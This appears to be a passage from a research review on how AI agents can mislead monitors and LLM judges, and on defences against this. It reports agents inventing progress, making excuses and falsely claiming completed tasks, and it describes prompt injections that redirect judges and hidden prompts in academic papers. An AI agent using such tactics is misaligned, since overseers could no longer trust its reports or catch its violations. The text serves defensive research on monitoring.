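Both unfaithful reasoning and a faithful record of motivated reasoning can reverse a monitor's correct verdict. In the example of the immediate reward, the thought that the model might not need the other offer in a year may really have influenced its choice. If researchers removed that thought and the model then chose differently, the trace would pass a common test of faithfulness. The thought would still be a poor reason to ignore a principle about long-term benefit. A more faithful trace would show the monitor more accurately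 how the model reached its decision, but the monitor would still have to recognise that the reason was bad.

A monitor can fail to flag a shortcut even when the model openly admits taking it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. One cue was a block of metadata with a field that named a wrong option as the answer. In one illustrative case, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had relied on the metadata, but the monitor accepted this as a reasonable part of following the prompt.

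In another illustration, the opposite happened. The model relied on a cue and hid this in its final response behind a plausible derivation, but the monitor still flagged it. Reading an honest trace can therefore lead a monitor to miss a problem, while it can still raise a correct alert after reading a misleading response. These single examples were chosen to show what can happen and don't indicate how often it does.

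The wider results suggest that the monitor raised false alarms more often than it missed switches to the cued answer. Yang and colleagues tested six open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and ethics questions with eight kinds of cue. Their main monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Llama's justifications had rarely misled. They estimate that, on average, 1.2% to 3.6% of all responses switched to the cued answer without being flagged, depending on the model tested. Another 31% to 59% kept the original answer, but the monitor flagged them anyway.

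Some false alarms came from text that should have cleared the model. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that the metadata gave C as the answer but described the metadata as possibly wrong, and the model kept its own answer of B. The monitor still flagged it for relying on the metadata. In another case, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the monitor, mistook a planted, misleading piece of code for an answer key and objected to an answer of D partly because the code accepted only C. Results also depended on the monitor. GPT-4o-mini raised many false alarms and missed little, while GPT-5-nano did the reverse.

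Longer traces did not seem to make these monitors easier to mislead. When Yang and colleagues applied eight methods for shortening or extending the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, longer responses were associated with fewer estimated escapes. Longer responses also mentioned the cues more often, which probably gave the monitor more evidence.

To make verdicts more consistent, Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor to return a structured report with exact quotations as evidence. It had the best balance of misses and false alarms on six of the eight kinds of cue. The quotations make it harder for the monitor to invent evidence, but they don't help it decide whether a quoted claim is true. In the constructed example, a monitor could quote the remark about the duplicate test word for word and still believe it.

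### How an average hides reversed verdicts

Yang and colleagues calculate escape rates by multiplying the share of responses that switched to the cued answer by the share of all responses that the monitor left unflagged, rather than by counting escapes directly. The result is correct only if the monitor is equally likely to flag a response whether or not the model followed the cue.

If 20 of 100 responses follow the cue and a monitor leaves 20 of the 100 unflagged, the formula gives 20% of 20%, or 4 escapes. The real number could be as low as 0, if the monitor flagged every response that followed the cue, or as high as 20, if it flagged none of them. Only a count of individual cases can determine the real number.

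The same problem arises when an evaluation compares a monitor's overall recall with and without the reasoning. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations, and the monitor catches 70 of them without the reasoning. When it reads the reasoning, it catches 15 more because the agent admits what it is doing, but it misses 10 that it had caught before because the agent has written a convincing excuse.

| | Caught with reasoning | Missed with reasoning | Total |
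|---|---|---|---|
| Caught without reasoning | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Missed without reasoning | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Recall rises from 70% to 75% in the example, but 10 of the 25 remaining misses are violations that the monitor would have caught without reading the reasoning. An evaluation that reports only the two recall figures would show a small improvement and hide these losses. The same five-point rise could come from catching 5 more violations and losing none, or from catching 30 more and losing 25 that the monitor would otherwise have caught.

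Those ten violations are unlikely to be a random sample, because they are the ones for which the agent had the best excuses. An agent that got better at making excuses would first add to their number. If five of the 15 admissions became successful excuses, the monitor would miss those five violations again, since it could not catch them from the answer alone. If excuses also reversed another five correct verdicts, recall would fall to 65%, below its level without the reasoning.

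An operator could run the monitor both ways and respond to an alert from either version. That would catch 85 of the 100 violations, but it would also combine the two versions' false alarms. If each version flags 5% of acceptable runs, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones.

Overall recall sets an upper limit on how many correct verdicts the reasoning can have reversed, because every such reversal is also a miss. Baker and colleagues' monitor missed only 5% of cheating runs when it read the reasoning, so the reasoning can have reversed a correct verdict in at most 5% of those runs. Howe and Carroll counted the correct verdicts that the reasoning reversed, but not the violations that the monitor caught only because of the reasoning. An operator therefore can't use their count to determine whether withholding the reasoning would have been better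 overall.

A study of physics problems gives a real example of an average that hides where a monitor improved. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three frontier models had written to difficult questions. Physicists and other language models helped them identify the first false step in each flawed solution. Eight monitors then looked for errors, with and without a trusted answer key. The key raised their balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. This measure is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed.

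Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, recall fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −20 to +3. The monitors had become better at noticing wrong answers but showed no sign of improvement at checking arguments. The 24 cases are few and contain honest mistakes rather than misconduct, but they resemble misconduct in a way that matters to a monitor, since the result looks fine.

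Yeadon and colleagues also reversed verdicts directly by giving seven of the monitors a false key that agreed with a solution's wrong answer. The monitors flagged these solutions 39 percentage points less often than they flagged the same solutions without a key. Every solution contained an error, so at least 39 in every 100 verdicts must have gone from right to wrong. The operator had assured the monitors that the key was correct, whereas an agent's justification comes with no such assurance, so a monitor has more reason to doubt it.

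## Why judges believe an agent's account over the record

A monitor that can see an agent's actions can check the agent's claims against them, but often doesn't. The clearest evidence comes from judges, which are language models that grade another model's work. In one test, a user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, but the agent clicked March 31 as the check-in date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, identified the wrong date and marked the task as failed. Researchers then rewrote the agent's reasoning to state that it had selected March 30 and seen the website confirm it, but left the click and the screenshots unchanged. The judge then marked the task as a success.

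### Changing only the reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) begins with a small experiment in which two versions of a web-browsing agent, both running on GPT-5-mini, attempted 50 tasks such as booking and shopping. One version reported its problems plainly, while the other was told to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both completed nearly the same share of tasks, but the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overrated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively. The style instructions might also have changed what the agent did, so this experiment could not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

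For the main experiment, the researchers used 800 recorded trajectories from 659 web tasks. Each step of a trajectory T has an observation o (such as a screenshot), a piece of reasoning c and an action a:

T = (o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)

Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in a trajectory T using one of five strategies, producing a trajectory T′ with the same observations and actions. Nine judges read the task, reasoning, actions and screenshots, and returned a verdict of success or failure. Since the rewriting can't change whether the agent completed the task, a good judge should give T and T′ the same verdict.

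The judgment flip rate is the share of trajectories that judge J passes after the rewriting, out of those it had failed before:

JFR = Pr[J(T′) = success | J(T) = failure]

The researchers also measured the change in the false positive rate (FPR), in percentage points and relative to its original value:

ΔFPR_abs = FPR(T′) − FPR(T)

ΔFPR_rel = ΔFPR_abs / FPR(T)

In *Gaming the Judge*, a positive verdict means success, so a false positive is a failed task that the judge calls successful. For a monitor that looks for failure or misconduct, the same error is a false negative.

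GPT-4o originally missed 29.2% of the failed tasks. When the reasoning was rewritten to include invented progress, its miss rate nearly doubled, rising 27.3 points to 56.5%. Its flip rate was higher than that rise, at 41.8%, because it counts only the tasks that GPT-4o had first judged as failures.

For 300 of the trajectories, an existing benchmark supplied the true outcome. GPT-5 labelled the other 500, and its labels matched one person's on all 50 tasks the researchers checked. However, the scores published for two weaker models on those tasks imply that one of the two outcomes occurred in only two or four of the 50, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises that outcome. Wrong labels would distort the miss rates, but they can't explain why a judge changed its verdict on a run that had not changed.

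### Confident wording and invented progress

Two of the five strategies changed only the style, making the agent sound confident or methodical. The other three added misleading content by inventing progress, inventing website problems, or slightly reinterpreting the task.

False claims about what happened misled the judges much more than tone did. Invented progress had the largest effect on average, and raised the miss rate by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Confident wording raised miss rates by 5 to 10 points, and methodical wording raised them by less.

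The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 90%", is relative. A relative increase can make a robust judge look fragile if its miss rate started low. When the reasoning blamed the website, o4-mini's miss rate rose by 117%, but that was a rise of only 7.5 points, from 6.4% to about 14%.

Judges' accuracy on the original reasoning did not show which of them would resist being misled. The table gives this accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of real successes that it passes.

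| Judge | F1 score | Miss rate, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6.4% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 15.6% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29.2% | 27 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 41.9% | 36 points |

GPT-4o had more misses than Claude Sonnet 4, but it passed 92% of real successes and Claude Sonnet 4 only 84%, so their F1 scores are almost the same. An operator choosing by F1 would see no reason to prefer either, although invented progress misled GPT-4o far more. Among these four judges, the original miss rate is a better guide than F1 to how easily invented progress misleads a judge, but four judges are too few to establish a rule.

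### Where the verdicts went wrong

Khalifa and colleagues read cases in which the verdict had flipped and found four recurrent errors. In the Beppu case, the judge trusted the agent's explanation over the evidence.

Other judges changed what the task required. One user asked for cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025, with their durations. The agent searched one company's website, found none and stopped. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at first failed the agent for clicking on irrelevant pages. When the agent's rewritten reasoning presented the same clicks as a systematic search, the judge called the lack of results "a valid outcome for the task".

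Judges also mistook effort for completion. An agent that had looked at only some of the relevant results passed once its reasoning stressed how systematic it had been. The fourth error was accepting excuses. One agent had to find a hotel but instead sent a contact form to the website's operators, and the judge accepted this because the agent's reasoning described problems with the site.

Only some of these errors are failures to check the record. The click shows that March 31 is the wrong date. But whether a thorough search that finds nothing counts as success can't be determined from the record, and the judge's second verdict on the cruises is at least arguable. The operator would have to define success more precisely for such cases.

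The judges might also have relied on the reasoning because they could not read the screenshots well. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o captions that GPT-5-mini had written for the screenshots. Invented progress then raised GPT-4o's miss rate by 17.5 points instead of 27.3, and its flip rate fell from 41.8% to 32.7%. Poor reading of images may explain part of the effect on GPT-4o, but most of it remained when all the evidence was text.

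### Why a claim can outweigh the evidence

A second model wrote the misleading reasoning in these experiments, so they don't show that agents write such things themselves. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents' unaltered claims in 9,876 customer-service trajectories from eight model families, on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those they told the customer that they had done what was asked. An agent might confirm a refund that the database did not contain. Qwen3-Max-Thinking made such false claims in 79% of its failures. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

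Advani then asked five judges whether the agents had completed their tasks. He used AUROC to measure how well each judge separated false claims of success from real successes. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the prompts.

The judges rated failed runs as more successful when the agent claimed to have completed the task than when it admitted failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 across three judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence of failure, but the judges were wrong to treat a claim of success as equally good evidence of success.

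The claim in the agent's final message is only part of the explanation. When Advani removed that message, the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 0.576 to 0.640. If the judges could work out the outcome from the tool results, removing the message should have helped much more. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification produced a similar score, 0.632. The judges seem to have had trouble using the evidence even without a confident final message to distract them.

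The text did contain useful clues. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But the classifier had learned the vocabulary of its domain, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure as confident claims changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

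Advani reports a similar weakness on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the judges saw only lists of software calls and the best score was 0.54. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test compared agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure. Both groups had failed, so a judge that correctly marked every run as a failure would also score about 0.5.

These experiments measured only the judges' behaviour, so any explanation of it is partly guesswork. One likely cause is that trusting the agent's reasoning usually works. A record of web actions can be hard to interpret, because a click on a numbered page element means little unless the agent explains what it was trying to do. In ordinary runs, most explanations are honest enough to help, and judges recognise fewer real successes without them.

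Checking a claim also takes more steps than accepting it. If the agent says the check-in date is March 30, that directly answers a question the judge has to settle. To test the claim, the judge must find one click in a trajectory of about 20 steps, read the date and compare it with the request. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists this kind of oversight among the known weaknesses of judges and calls it "argument blindness", meaning that the judge fails to notice that the agent passed a wrong value to a tool.

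Later steps may give no hint that a check is needed. After choosing the wrong date, the booking agent correctly filtered for breakfast and dinner and picked the cheapest room. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long computer tasks, describes the same problem in an agent that draws the wrong shape, then recolours and exports it as requested. The run looks successful unless the judge goes back to check the shape.

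A judge that believes agents' false accounts can also encourage them if developers train agents on its scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an ordinary benchmark gives a failed run the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. A judge that believes the claim gives that run a higher score than one where the agent admits failure.

### Warnings, rubrics and extra computation

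The simplest remedy is to tell the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning and to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. Khalifa and colleagues tested such a warning against invented progress and found that it helped most, in proportion, for the judges that were least affected without it. The warning reduced the rise in the miss rate from 7.5 points to 3 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.

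A rubric method called WebJudge, in which the judge first lists the key points a task requires and then checks whether the agent met each one, also helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. Several judges still had rises of 10 points or more with either remedy. The rubric specifies what to check but not where to find the answer, so a judge with "check-in on March 30" on its list can still tick it off because the agent claims to have done it.

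Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, developed a rubric from runs whose real outcomes they knew. A program repeatedly revised the rubric to bring the judge's verdicts closer to those outcomes. On customer-service tasks, the judge, a small model with 7 billion parameters, passed 17.3% of failed runs with a generic rubric and 11.5% with the revised one. The paper describes this as a reduction of roughly half, though it is a third. The approach is sensible, but the whole difference comes from three runs and could easily be chance.

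Another option is to use more computation on each verdict, either by taking the majority of several votes from the judge or by letting it reason for longer before answering. *Gaming the Judge* reports its results as percentages, which must be relative increases because GPT-4o's miss rate started at 29% and could not have risen by 93 percentage points.

| Judge and remedy | Relative rise, confident wording | Relative rise, invented progress |
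|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 4 votes | about 23% | about 93% |
| GPT-4o, 32 votes | about 15% | about 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 23% | about 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 8,000 tokens of reasoning | 12% | about 22% |

Going from 4 votes to 32 took eight times the computation but reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o only from about 27 percentage points to 24 or 25, assuming its original miss rate stayed near 29%. Longer reasoning did more for Claude Sonnet 4, although the benefit against confident wording shrank at larger reasoning budgets.

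Taking a majority vote over several judgments reduces occasional errors but not a mistake the judge makes most of the time. Suppose a judge accepts a certain false account 30% of the time. With five independent votes, the majority accepts it only 16% of the time. But if the judge accepts the account 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 84% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. This could explain the finding that extra votes reduced the effect of confident wording proportionally more than the effect of invented progress, since invented claims may more often persuade the judge on most of its attempts.

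### What distrust costs

The remedies that made judges harder to mislead also made them reject more good work. Removing the reasoning or adding a strong warning cut the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but the share of real successes that the judges recognised fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The judges that were hardest to mislead also recognised the fewest real successes.

Without the reasoning, the judge has no false account to believe. Any flips that remain can't come from the rewritten text, and may come from the loss of honest remarks that had revealed a failure. Khalifa and colleagues also removed the unaltered reasoning to see what it contributed, and most judges got worse. o4-mini lost the most, recognising about 67 of every 100 successful runs without the reasoning, compared with 80 with it. The share of passes that were correct did not improve much.

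They conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress. Lowering a monitor's alert threshold has a similar effect. A stricter judge may be good enough for a developer comparing two agents, as long as it is equally strict with both. But if an operator has a person review every alert, 10 to 20 more false alarms per 100 acceptable runs would usually be too many.

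A judge can only do better if it has another way to establish what happened, such as checking claims against logs. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes one such judge, which can't see the agent's reasoning or code and is instructed to judge from what happened, "not from any account of it".

### How far the results carry over

The nine judges in Gaming the Judge date from 2024 and 2025, so their miss rates are poor estimates for the models developers use now. Advani's newest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also from 2025. In Gaming the Judge, the judges with the best visual reasoning, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were among the most robust. This suggests that newer judges would do better, but the models that write the reasoning have improved too.

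Some newer judges can inspect the record themselves. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses GPT-5.5 as a judge that can open the agent's files, view images one at a time and return to suspicious parts of the trajectory. Such a judge could look up the check-in date. This description does not test the judge's resistance to rewritten reasoning, so it is unclear how often the judge would make that check when the agent confidently implies there is no need.

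These experiments also differ from most monitoring because the judge decides whether an agent succeeded, while a monitor looks for misconduct rather than mistakes such as clicking the wrong date. A monitor told to look for deception might start out more suspicious. But the web agents could not alter the websites they used, whereas an agent that writes code or edits files can change some of the evidence as well as its account of it, which would make the monitor's job harder.

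### When a judge knows the consequences

Text can also change a verdict without making any claim about the case. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judges what would happen to the model they were grading. The judges rated 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, first with no mention of consequences and then with a statement in their instructions that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

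The effect was clearest when the response to a harmful request was only subtly harmful. The table shows how often each judge rated these responses unsafe on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Howe and Carroll also used.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
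| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The prospect of deployment produced the largest drop in judges' strictness. Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make judges stricter, because passing a harmful model would then expose more people to it. They suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them lenient whenever the stakes seem high, but they did not test this.

The effect was less consistent on a second dataset, WildGuard, where Qwen2.5-72B did not become more lenient toward subtly harmful responses under any of the statements and in two cases became slightly stricter. Gupta and colleagues report that judges became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons across the two datasets, but they count ties as lenient. Their appendix shows fewer unsafe ratings in 46 comparisons, more in 16 and no change in 10. Some of the 46 are improvements, because they involve safe responses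 that the judge had wrongly rated unsafe.

Only DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that the judge had considered the consequences, and report none in 4,560 judgments. If that is right, an operator who read the judge's reasoning would not learn why its verdicts had softened. But the search used a fixed list of words and phrases, so it could have missed a paraphrase. A fault in the search could also explain the zero, because the list included "consequence" and "production", ordinary words that a judge would probably use now and then when discussing harmful requests.

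The statements about consequences were in the operator's instructions, so an operator can avoid this influence by leaving them out. An agent could still mention the consequences of an alert in its reasoning, which the monitor would read. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, and a judge might give such statements less weight than statements in its own instructions.

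## How injected instructions redirect a monitor, and what limits them

An injected instruction changes what a judge does with its evidence, whereas a false account of a booking gives the judge bad evidence. Injected instructions work because language models don't reliably distinguish text they should obey from text they should only examine.

### Instructions and data in one text

A language model receives the operator's criteria and the contents of a web page as tokens in one sequence, and the same network processes all of them. It has no separate channel for data, whereas ordinary software can have one. A database program, for example, can receive a customer's name through a channel whose contents never run as commands. Training teaches the language model to act on some passages and treat others as data, using clues such as wording, headings and position, but injected text can carry the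 same clues.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of the risks of AI agents, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call vulnerability to injected instructions an architectural problem that a better system prompt can't remove. They cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, followed roughly one in four injected instructions.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, since users often ask agents to follow the steps in a file or deal with the requests in an email. A monitor needs the user's request to know what the agent was allowed to do, but it should never take instructions from anything the agent read or wrote. An operator can therefore apply stricter defences to the monitor than to the agent.

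Outside text usually reaches a monitor through tool results, as it did in the deleted-test example. The agent may then quote the text in its reasoning or copy it into a later tool call, such as when it saves part of a web page to a new file. Removing tool results from the monitor's input may still leave these copies. A summary of the tool results can also pass on an instruction, because the model that writes the summary reads the original. The agent can also address the monitor on its own initiative, and OpenAI has seen some of its agents try to do this.

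If a hundred agents open the same file containing an injected instruction, all hundred trajectories will contain that instruction, and a monitor that follows it once will probably follow it often. The monitor's misses would then come in clusters, so a miss rate measured on ordinary runs would predict them poorly.

### What an injection can change

In the simplest case, the monitor returns the verdict that the injected text specifies, regardless of the evidence. If the monitor returns a score, the injection only has to move that score across the alert threshold.

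An injection can also narrow the criteria a monitor uses to identify misconduct, while the monitor still examines the evidence. This may be harder to notice afterwards, because the monitor's explanation can describe the agent's actions accurately and apply the altered criteria consistently. To detect the change, a reviewer would have to compare the explanation with the operator's original instructions.

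Finally, the monitor may return something that the operator's software can't read as a verdict. If the software treats a missing verdict as "no alert", the injection has caused a miss without persuading the monitor of anything. If it treats a missing verdict as an alert, the run goes to review, but anyone who can cause many such failures can waste the reviewers' time.

### A test of fifteen attacks on judges

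Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on language-model judges, using 13 models in all. The attacker controlled only the answer under evaluation and could not change the judge's instructions. An outsider who plants text in a file has similarly limited control over what a monitor reads.

The tasks covered translation, summarising, programming, logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, and each had a good reference answer. A small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, people checked that it was poor, and an attack then modified it. Eight of the attacks used fixed templates or simple edits, and seven used a computer search. The judge scored the poor answer on a ten-point scale in one version of the test and chose between it and the reference in the other.

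The strongest attack combined several simpler ones. Across four judges on translation, it succeeded 94.55% of the time against scoring and 51.06% against comparison. The two figures measure very different things. For scoring, Li and colleagues calculated a net rise for each answer, where s is the judge's score and q is an automatic measure of the answer's quality from 0 to 1:

net rise = 0.1 × (s_after − s_before) − (q_after − q_before)

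Any net rise above zero counted as a success. An answer whose score went from 2 to 3 would count, although it would still fail any sensible pass mark. The subtraction also means that an attack can succeed without changing the judge's score. If the added text lowers the measured quality by 0.05 and the judge's score stays at 2, the net rise is 0.05. The 94.55% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack would reverse a verdict.

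The average net rise in score is more informative than the success rate. In a wider test of ten judges and seven attacks, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time but produced an average net rise of only 0.118, or about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. A shift that small would mostly matter for cases already close to a monitor's threshold. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did worse, with an average net rise of 0.256, and one attack raised its scores by 0.86, nearly the whole scale.

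In the comparison test, an attack succeeded when the judge failed to prefer the reference. Li and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would fail half the time. The strongest attack succeeded 51% of the time, which made the four judges about as unreliable as that. The 51% includes any mistakes the judges would have made without an attack.

Judges were easier to mislead on tasks without a clear right answer. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the failure rate was 74.0% for code summaries and 69.6% for text summaries, but about 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Deciding whether an agent's shortcut was acceptable, as a monitor might, is more like judging a summary than judging a mathematics answer. Failure rates also varied by judge. On mathematics, the average was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

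Neither reasoning ability nor training as a judge gave consistent protection. The wording of the judge's prompt had a large effect, but the effect differed from model to model. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed 37.5% of the time with a plain prompt and 96.25% with a more detailed one, while Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate fell from 6.67% to zero. Li and colleagues searched for a better prompt and reduced Mistral's rate under that attack to 14.17%. They report that the new prompt consistently beat the existing ones, but OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, failed 6.1% of the time with it and only 2.1% with the detailed prompt. A monitor prompt that resists injections on one model may therefore not do so on another.

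Each of the eight defences either stopped many attacks but interfered with ordinary judging, or left ordinary judging nearly intact but stopped almost no attacks. The table gives results on translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded without a defence (66% in the comparison for the structured format). For the first three defences, the last column shows the share of harmless answers they let through. For the others, it shows how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

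| Defence | Attack success remaining | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| The same check on short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask another model whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Break words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Put delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeat the judge's instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
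| Warn the judge about injections | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Use a structured format with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

Li and colleagues rate the extra model as the best compromise because they weight remaining attacks and lost function equally. That weighting would not suit most monitoring. If 10 of 10,000 runs contained an injection, a detector that blocked a third of harmless text would stop about 3,330 harmless runs to catch at most 10 attacks.

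They also tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud. In the one case they tried, the standard attacks barely changed its scores, but a more elaborate attack made them swing widely. For one version of the service, the overall score fell to about 1 in some attempts and rose to about 8 in another, although the flawed part of the answer stayed the same. We can't tell from one case how common this is.

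### Hidden instructions in research papers

*Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a July 2025 news report that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their research papers. According to the report, most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, asked for a favourable review, and were invisible to an ordinary reader.

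Much like a monitor, a language model that reviews a paper reads text from someone with an interest in the result, and other people rely on its verdict. Some authors saw hiding instructions in their papers as self-defence. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) reports a complaint from an author who suspected that a reviewer had used a language model. That reviewer recommended rejection and stopped responding, although the other two leaned towards acceptance, and the editors did not bring in a replacement. Hidden instructions can be discovered because many authors also post their papers and source files to a public repository, where anyone can download the files and read text that the finished page conceals.

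The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treated hidden prompts intended to obtain a favourable review as misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. Its 2025 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), compared submitting a paper with such a prompt to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The statement accepted hidden prompts that only detect whether a reviewer is using a language model.

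ICML then used such prompts itself, hiding instructions in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes. Organisers identified 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result, belonging to 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in order to have their own work considered. Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026), citing Nature, puts the rejections at about 2% of all submissions. A person checked every flagged review to avoid false accusations, according to ICML.

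The method could work only if the reviewer's language model acted on the hidden text, so ICML's results are evidence that injections worked outside the laboratory in 2026. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a language model without being caught. They also don't show how often authors' instructions improved a verdict in 2025, because a model might follow a harmless instruction that leaves a trace in the review and still refuse to praise a bad paper.

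NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also put hidden prompts into its submissions. Several reviewers noticed the prompts, and the organisers had to tell reviewers not to penalise the authors. In The Transmitter, one reviewer, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, called the prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. The operator of a monitor can use the same technique to test it, by adding a harmless instruction to some test trajectories and checking whether the monitor's output changes.

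### Marking untrusted text

An operator can use delimiters to mark the parts of the input that the monitor should treat only as evidence. A method called spotlighting goes further by changing how the untrusted text appears throughout, to remind the model to treat it only as evidence.

Marking shows the model where text came from, but doesn't guarantee that the model acts on that information. In Li and colleagues' test, delimiters, a warning and repeated instructions each left attack success slightly higher than with no defence, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Syed and colleagues find better evidence for spotlighting, but mainly from controlled tests. An agent that repeatedly retrieves and rewrites hostile text may lose the marks.

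Marking is still worth doing because it adds almost no overhead. It also supports other defences, since a model can't be trained to treat a source as untrusted unless its input identifies that source.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, and text from a tool has no authority. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the developer rewards the response that follows the higher-ranking one.

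This training makes the model more likely to obey the operator without adding any computation when the model runs. Syed and colleagues conclude that it reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and note that researchers have tested it mostly on models answering single prompts and less on deployed agents. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have to repeat the training whenever they replace the underlying model.

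The structured format in Li and colleagues' table comes from StruQ, a method of this kind. They used its formatting and its filter for reserved markers, but not the training that teaches a model to respect them. Attack success fell by only 6.5 percentage points on average, and the effect varied a lot between language pairs. This result doesn't show how well StruQ works with that training.

False justifications could still mislead a monitor that ranked instructions perfectly. A false claim in a file that a test is obsolete isn't an instruction, so the ranking doesn't apply to it.

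Another option is to have several different models vote. Maloyan (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that this made attacks on a weak judge much less successful.

### Detectors

A detector examines text for injections before or while another model uses it. Earlier detectors missed injections in long texts and gave no reasons for their decisions. AgentWatcher, a detector for agents, addresses both weaknesses.

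It first looks for the outside text that seems to have influenced the agent's latest action. To do this, it uses attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. For each token i of the outside text, it averages the attention that the tokens of the action a pay to it, across all L layers and all H attention heads in each layer:

A(i) = (1 / (L · H · |a|)) · Σ_l Σ_h Σ_j Attn_{l,h}(i, j)

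Here j runs over the |a| tokens of the action. Single tokens give noisy results, so AgentWatcher averages A over every run of ten neighbouring tokens:

S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + … + A(i+9)) / 10

It selects the three highest-scoring runs whose surrounding text doesn't overlap, and keeps 150 tokens before each run and 50 after it. The next stage reads at most about 630 tokens of outside text, however long the trajectory is.

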